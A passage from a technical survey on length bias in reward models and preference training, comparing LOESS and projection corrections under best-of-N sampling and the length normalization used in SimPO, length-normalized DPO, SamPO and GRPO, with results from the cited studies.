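Subtracting a length trend fitted across all prompts can create a bias toward shorter answers. For example, a factual question has answers of 50 and 150 tokens, both scored 1, and an essay question has answers of 350 and 450 tokens, both scored 3. The reward model has no length preference within either prompt, but the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.95, and the best-fit line has a slope of 0.6 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting this line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it also puts the shorter answer to each question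 0.6 points ahead, so best-of-N will always pick it. With thousands of prompts whose typical answer lengths vary smoothly, a LOESS curve can pick up the same trend between prompts.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same point about judge models. In its example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the top score, so the choice is effectively random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The judge's scores can still correlate well with quality over the whole dataset if the judge does well on easy prompts.

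The pooled correlation between score and length can be misleading for real reward models. AllenAI-Llama heavily penalized verbose solutions on GSM8K, but its scores on RewardBench 2 had a pooled correlation of 0.37 with length, which suggests a preference for long answers. Removing the verbosity direction raised the pooled correlation to 0.44, so a developer who looked only at that number would think the correction had made the bias worse.

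#### Both corrections under best-of-N

*One Bias After Another* compared the two corrections using best-of-64 sampling from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For GSM8K, it fitted both on 512 questions and tested them on 807 others. For AlpacaEval, it fitted them on 293 prompts and tested them on 512. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates of answers chosen with a correction against those chosen without one, so 50% means no change.

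| Reward model | AlpacaEval: LOESS | AlpacaEval: projection | GSM8K: uncorrected | GSM8K: LOESS | GSM8K: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
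| Average | 49.7% | 51.1% | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

On AlpacaEval, LOESS reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. Within prompts, however, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. The projection reduced the within-prompt figure to 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this study's, use these results as evidence that a correction can succeed on the measure it was designed to improve and still fail in use.

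On GSM8K, LOESS had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favoring longer answers to the same question. This is probably because hard questions tend to get long answers that are often wrong, so the pooled curve slopes downward and subtracting it raises the scores of long answers. AllenAI-Llama's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

The projection did better, but its average gain of 0.7 points on GSM8K comes almost entirely from DeBERTa. The accuracy of the answers chosen by the four stronger reward models changed by no more than 0.2 points. These models' scores had almost no within-question correlation with length before the projection, and 64 attempts by one small model probably include few solutions as long as the 477-word rewrites.

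On AlpacaEval, the projection made AllenAI-Llama's choices significantly worse, even though this reward model had the most room to improve in the earlier test. Unlike in that test, the direction came from the two longest and two shortest of 64 ordinary answers to each prompt. Those answers differ in content as well as length, so the direction may include some of the completeness that makes longer answers better. According to the study, the choice of data for building the direction matters, and the tradeoff between length and correctness is harder to measure when answers can't be checked.

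Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, also found that LOESS can hurt best-of-N on mathematics. They tested it on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and gives the whole solution the score of its worst step. With 16 solutions per problem from Llama 3 70B, LOESS lowered accuracy on 500 competition problems from 44.8% to 39.0% and made the chosen solutions slightly longer. A plain length penalty shortened them and left accuracy unchanged. LOESS also lowered accuracy with two other language models and on a second benchmark. The size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because Huang and colleagues designed LOESS for whole answers, and Zheng and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method.

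## Length-normalized preference objectives

DPO uses no separate reward model, so developers who want to correct its length bias have to change the objective. One way is to divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, which makes the score an average over tokens instead of a sum. The best-known objective of this kind is SimPO (simple preference optimization), published in 2024. Other developers have since added the same division to DPO.

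### Average log-probability and the SimPO loss

Suppose the winner of a preference pair has 300 tokens and the loser 100, and the model gives both an average log-probability of −0.9 per token (a typical token probability of about 41%). The total log-probabilities are then −270 and −90. An objective that used these totals as rewards would start the winner 180 points behind only because it is longer. If the loser's total stayed the same, the winner's average would have to rise above −0.3 (about 74%) to overtake it. Training would have to make the model far more confident about long text, regardless of its quality.

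Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average instead:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k}\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x).$$

Both answers now score −0.9, and any rise in the winner's average puts it ahead. The average was already a common way to rank candidate texts and to score the options in multiple-choice tests. SimPO multiplies it by a constant β to get the implicit reward and puts that into the Bradley-Terry model:

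$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The target margin γ is how far the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. Normalization makes it easy for the winner's average to overtake the loser's, but the margin requires a much larger lead. For one of their models, Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6, so the winner's average has to lead by 0.8 per token before the loss treats the pair as even. In the example, the winner would have that lead if it stayed at −0.9 while the loser fell to −1.7.

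SimPO has no reference model, which cut training time by about 20% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO but also makes SimPO depend heavily on normalization. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so both answers in the example start with an implicit reward of zero. Without dividing by length, SimPO would learn almost entirely from pairs with long winners, because a long winner whose reward starts 180 points below the loser's would have a training weight of almost 1, while a short winner that starts 180 points above would have a weight of almost 0.

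| Objective | Implicit reward | Reference model | How length enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × total change in log-probability | yes | changes add up over tokens |
| Length-regularized DPO | the same | yes | the loss adds a fixed price per token |
| SimPO | β × average log-probability | no | the average replaces the total |
| Length-normalized DPO | β × average change in log-probability | yes | the average replaces the total |

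A length penalty requires choosing a per-token coefficient, which length-regularized DPO uses to reduce the weight of every pair that the longer answer won. Length normalization has no such coefficient. If two answers have the same average log-probability per token, their pair has the same weight whether the longer or the shorter one won.

### What SimPO achieved in 2024

Meng and colleagues started from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: two they had fine-tuned on example conversations ("base" in the tables) and two ready-made instruction-following models ("instruct"). They then trained all four on pairs built from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers with AI ratings. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

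| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length-regularized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat the best of eight other methods by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Training Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%. The released model moved from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters in September 2024.

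To find out how much of this came from normalization, they removed it and the margin separately on the two Mistral models.

| Objective | Base: length-controlled | Base: raw | Instruct: length-controlled | Instruct: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| Without the margin | 16.8% | 14.3% | 30.9% | 34.2% |
| Without normalization | 11.9% | 13.2% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 26.8% | 24.9% |

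Removing normalization lowered the length-controlled win rate by 10 to 13 points, and the resulting models wrote long, repetitive text. The raw win rate fell as well, so the result doesn't depend on AlpacaEval's length correction. But the ablation tested an objective with neither normalization nor a reference model, so it doesn't measure how much normalization would add to DPO, whose reference model already removes the 180-point handicap.

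Without length normalization, the model learned unevenly from the pairs, as the weights predict. The winner's average log-probability stayed below the loser's in pairs that the shorter answer had won. With normalization, it ended up above the loser's regardless of the difference in length.

Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length on held-out data. It was 0.82 without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, whose correlation was similar to that of the model before preference training. They conclude that DPO's reference model implicitly normalizes for length, though less fully than dividing by length does.

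But a lower correlation didn't mean shorter answers. On the Mistral base model, SimPO's answers averaged 1,868 characters, compared with 1,477 for DPO and 914 before preference training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't fully reflect the length of generated text. As better evidence that SimPO hardly exploits length, they cite its length-controlled win rate, which they say is consistently higher than its raw one. On the Mistral instruct model, however, the length-controlled rate was lower, at 32.1% compared with 34.8%. The evidence is also weak because a length-controlled rate above the raw rate mostly shows that a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's. DPO's length-controlled rate was higher than its raw rate in all four settings.

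The most worrying results came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers are either right or wrong. All four models trained with SimPO solved fewer of these problems than they had before that training.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length-regularized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 18.1% | 22.2% |
| Mistral, instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 37.0% | 35.3% |
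| Llama 3, base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3, instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 43.9% | 50.7% |

SimPO's accuracy was 5 and 7 points lower than DPO's in two settings and within a point of it in the other two. Meng and colleagues suspect that the training data, the training settings or a mismatch in the test's prompt format caused the loss of accuracy. Length normalization can't be the only cause, since DPO and length-regularized DPO also lost accuracy.

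The training data probably mattered. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 30,000 preference pairs made from math problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.7% to 81.9% with DPO and 82.1% with SimPO. On the harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 54.2% to 54.6% with DPO and 54.9% with SimPO. SimPO did not lower accuracy in this setting, but its results were practically indistinguishable from DPO's.

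### Normalization without a derivation

DPO's implicit reward follows from an objective with a KL penalty. SimPO was published without such a derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply one for part of it. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is a measure of how varied the model's answers are:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

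The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward gives α log π(y | x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers are compared, as Z(x) does in DPO. The resulting loss has no reference model, but it uses the total log-probability rather than the average. Çağatan and Akgün describe both the division by length and the margin as empirical additions that don't follow from the objective.

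They then tested the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it has just written. The bonus for an answer is −α log π(y | x), so if the log-probability averages −0.9 per token, a 300-token answer would earn 270α and a 100-token answer 90α. To avoid rewarding longer answers in this way, they divided the bonus by the answer's length. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts.

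Length normalization didn't reliably prevent over-optimization. At the learning rate that worked for ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, all three models over-optimized the reward. At lower rates the smallest and largest models were stable, but the smallest did equally well with no entropy bonus. The middle-sized model, with 2.8 billion parameters, over-optimized at every setting and never beat its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the model drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the drift. Each configuration ran only once, on one task, so the middle-sized model's odd behavior may be due to chance.

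The SimPO paper argues that the method avoids this failure mainly because it trains on a fixed set of answers, and partly because the margin substitutes for the reference model. During DPO training, the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the winner and loser stayed within a narrow range, so a constant can do a similar job. Normalization controls one way to exploit the objective, but something else has to keep the model close to text it can write well.

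### Adding the division to DPO

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides DPO's implicit reward by length:

$$\hat r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Comparing length-normalized DPO with ordinary DPO best isolates the effect of normalization, because both have a reference model and neither has a margin. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *RainbowPO*, which tested seven components proposed for improving DPO. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, sampled five answers to each prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The full RainbowPO method combines normalization with a modified reference model and a weight for each pair that depends on how uncertain the reference model is.

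| Objective | GPT-4 judge: length-controlled | GPT-4 judge: raw | Llama judge: length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 2,169 |
| DPO with normalization | 44.3% | 42.4% | 61.4% | 1,942 |
| RainbowPO | 51.7% | 47.9% | 63.9% | 1,878 |
| RainbowPO without normalization | 45.7% | 42.4% | 57.4% | 2,108 |

Adding normalization to DPO made answers 10% shorter and left the raw win rate unchanged with GPT-4 as the judge, as a length correction should if the removed text was padding. The gain of 2.4 points appears only after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, so it depends on that adjustment being sound. Normalization still helped more than any other single addition, averaged over both judges and both kinds of win rate. It had a larger effect within the full method, where removing it lowered the length-controlled win rate by about 6 points and the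 raw win rate by 5.5 points, more than removing either of the other two components.

The first comparison is weaker evidence because the same study by Zhao and colleagues reports a better-tuned DPO model, with a length-controlled win rate of 43.7% and a raw win rate of 43.9%. Normalized DPO leads that model by 0.6 points on the length-controlled rate and trails it by 1.6 points on the raw rate, although it may have been tuned less. Normalized DPO's answers are still 15% shorter.

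DPO's win rate fell steadily as Zhao and colleagues raised the margin, and adding a margin to normalized DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.5 points. They conclude, much as Çağatan and Akgün do, that SimPO's margin works as a replacement for the reference model. This suggests that normalization carries over to other objectives but the margin doesn't.

The Allen Institute for AI used length-normalized DPO to train Tulu 3, a major family of open models. According to the 2024 technical report *Tulu 3*, the developers compared it with ordinary DPO and SimPO while building early versions of the models and chose it because it performed best. They expected length normalization to reduce the length bias common in human and AI preferences.

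#### When both answers become less likely

A normalized loss can lower the probability of both answers, as DPO often does. If the winner's average in the first example drops from −0.9 to −1.5 and the loser's from −0.9 to −2.5, the winner leads by a full point, yet the model has become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody has rated. Im and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability near its starting value:

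$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\pi(y)$ is the exponential of the average log-probability, or roughly the typical token probability. In the example, the sum of the two falls from 0.81 to 0.31, so the penalty is about 0.96λ. The formula would be useless without normalization. The 100-token answer starts out $e^{180}$ times as probable as the 300-token one, so in a sum of raw probabilities the longer answer would have no influence.

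Im and colleagues tested length-normalized DPO with and without the penalty, removing it by setting λ to zero. Length-controlled win rates on three models were 0.7 to 1.9 points higher with the penalty. This test doesn't show what normalization adds to ordinary DPO, because its scores come from different runs than those in the main comparison. The penalized method scores 25.0% on Llama 3.1 8B in one table and 29.4% in the other.

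SimPO did not always beat DPO in the main comparison. Its length-controlled win rate was higher on Mistral 7B Instruct (26.3% against 23.7%) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (26.7% against 21.7%). But on OLMo 7B, which had only basic instruction training and started at 4.5%, SimPO reached 5.2% and DPO 9.0%. SimPO worked best on OLMo with the settings that changed the model least.

### Sampling tokens instead of averaging them

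Another way to stop long answers from accumulating more implicit reward is to count the same number of tokens from both answers in a pair. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Regularization* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with SamPO, which keeps every token of the shorter answer, randomly samples the same number from the longer one, and computes DPO's implicit rewards from only those tokens.

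In the earlier example, where training raised every token's log-probability by 0.02, ordinary DPO gave the 300-token answer an implicit reward of 0.6 and the 100-token answer 0.2. SamPO samples 100 of the longer answer's tokens, so both answers get 0.2. On average, the gap between the two rewards under SamPO equals the gap under length-normalized DPO multiplied by the length of the shorter answer.

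That multiplication is the main practical difference between the two methods. Under normalization, a pair of 20-token answers and a pair of 1,000-token answers get rewards of the same size if the change per token is the same. Under SamPO, the long pair's rewards are 50 times as large, as they are in DPO. SamPO therefore removes the longer answer's advantage within a pair, but long pairs still have more influence than short ones.

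Sampling also adds noise. If a response was preferred because of one 20-token sentence, a sample of a third of the response's tokens contains about seven from that sentence, and some samples contain far fewer. Averaging always includes the whole sentence, but at a lower weight per token. Lu and colleagues report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO on three language models and a range of benchmarks.

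### Is an average neutral about length?

Dividing by length is neutral when training has changed every token's log-probability equally. Otherwise the average can favor short answers or long ones. The table uses made-up changes in log-probability for the tokens of three answers from the five-answer example (the short correct A, its padded version B and the more complete E). In the first case, A's tokens have risen by 0.02 each, B's padding hasn't changed, and E's additional content has risen by 0.01 per token. In the second case, every token has risen by 0.02. The table omits the factor β.

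| Answer | Tokens | Case 1: total | Case 1: average | Case 2: total | Case 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 100 | 2 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.020 |
| B: A with padding | 300 | 2 | 0.007 | 6 | 0.020 |
| E: more complete | 300 | 4 | 0.013 | 6 | 0.020 |

In the first case, the total correctly ties A with B and puts E ahead. The average undervalues E and puts it below A, because E's extra content is useful but less valuable per token than the core of the answer. In the second case, the total rewards B's padding. The average corrects this but still gives E no credit for being more complete.

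Zhao and colleagues note that choosing the answer with the highest normalized reward is equivalent to applying a length penalty whose rate may depend on the prompt. That rate is the highest average reward per token among the answers available for the prompt. In the first case it is 0.02 per token, which is more than the reward per token that E's additional content adds.

When the rewards are negative, the length penalty is negative too, so it becomes a bonus for length. If the log-probabilities of A's tokens had each fallen by 0.02, its average would be −0.020, and padding it with 200 unchanged tokens would raise the average to −0.007. Negative rewards are common in practice. Im and colleagues measured the change in log-probability over more than 55,000 tokens for each of eight trained models, covering four objectives and two starting models, and the average change was negative in all eight.

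Two answers can have the same normalized reward even though their probabilities have changed by very different amounts. A rise of 0.02 in log-probability per token makes a 100-token answer about 7 times as likely and a 300-token answer about 400 times as likely. In DPO's derivation, β is a single number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes change from the reference model. Normalization in effect divides β by the answer's length, so longer answers get a weaker penalty. For Llama 3.1 8B, Im and colleagues chose β = 0.01 for DPO and β = 3 for their normalized version. Dividing 3 by the length gives 0.01 for a 300-token answer, the same as in DPO, and 0.003 for a 1,000-token answer.

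#### What signal the division loses

During preference training, the labels still determine which answer the model should favor. If annotators chose E over A, the normalized loss pushes E's average log-probability per token above A's, which the model can achieve by making the additional content more likely. Normalization therefore doesn't teach the model that A is better, as an excessive length penalty can. It does change how strongly training adjusts each token's probability.

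Suppose E won because of a 20-token warning that A lacks. Those tokens make up 7% of E's 300, so they get 7% of the weight that the normalized loss gives to E. In a 1,000-token answer, the same warning would get 2%. A short error likewise has less influence in a longer answer. In ordinary DPO, a token's weight doesn't depend on the answer's length.

Training seems to act mostly on a small number of tokens. Im and colleagues measured a Mistral model after DPO and found that 5% of the tokens accounted for about two thirds of the total fall in log-probability. Averaging spreads these changes over the whole answer. The tokens that changed most may not be the ones that made an answer better or worse, since many of them were punctuation marks, line breaks and common words like "the".

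Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of normalization separately from SimPO's margin and lack of a reference model. Their evidence is a win rate on one benchmark with one starting model, and a win rate can't show whether the 10% reduction in text removed padding or useful detail. To find out, researchers would need to compare ordinary and length-normalized DPO on an audit set that contains both padded and complete answers. A test of correctness would also help, because the GSM8K results cover only SimPO, which adds normalization and a margin and removes the reference model all at once.

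### The same division in GRPO

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, also divides by length, but in the training loss and not in the reward. The formula in Wang, Xu and colleagues' *R²PO* (2026) shows how it works. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer shares that advantage, and the loss then averages over the answer's tokens. Leaving out the clipping and the KL term, each token gets a push of

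$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|},$$

where A_i is the answer's advantage and |y_i| its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.0025 if it has 400. The longer the wrong answer, the less training discourages each of its tokens.

Dividing by length is more than a change of scale, even though the pushes on all the tokens add up to −1 either way. To raise the expected reward, training has to apply the full advantage to every token. Dividing by length has the same effect as dividing the advantage, so training treats a 400-token mistake as only a quarter as bad as a 100-token one.

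A checker scores four answers from the running example, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| E: correct, more complete | 300 | +1 | +0.0033 |
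| C: wrong, long | 300 | −1 | −0.0033 |
| D: wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |

The checker treats C and D as equally bad, but training discourages C only a third as much as D. Among correct answers the effect reverses, and training encourages A three times as much as E. A model that solves most of its problems should therefore drift toward shorter answers, and one that fails most of them toward longer ones. This length bias arises even though the checker ignores length.

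In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a study of the recipe behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoning model, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO's loss artificially lengthens answers during training, especially wrong ones. Some of the growth in answer length during such runs therefore comes from the loss, which complicates the popular view that longer answers show a model is learning to think for longer.

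Dr. GRPO, the fix proposed by Liu and colleagues, divides by a constant instead of each answer's length, so a long wrong answer is penalized as much per token as a short one. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the answers get right. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO used fewer tokens while maintaining reasoning performance. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

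In *R²PO*, Wang and colleagues still use the original GRPO formula, which divides by answer length, and report less length bias from a different change. They sample training answers from a modified version of the model, which produces more varied attempts, and then train the model itself on them.
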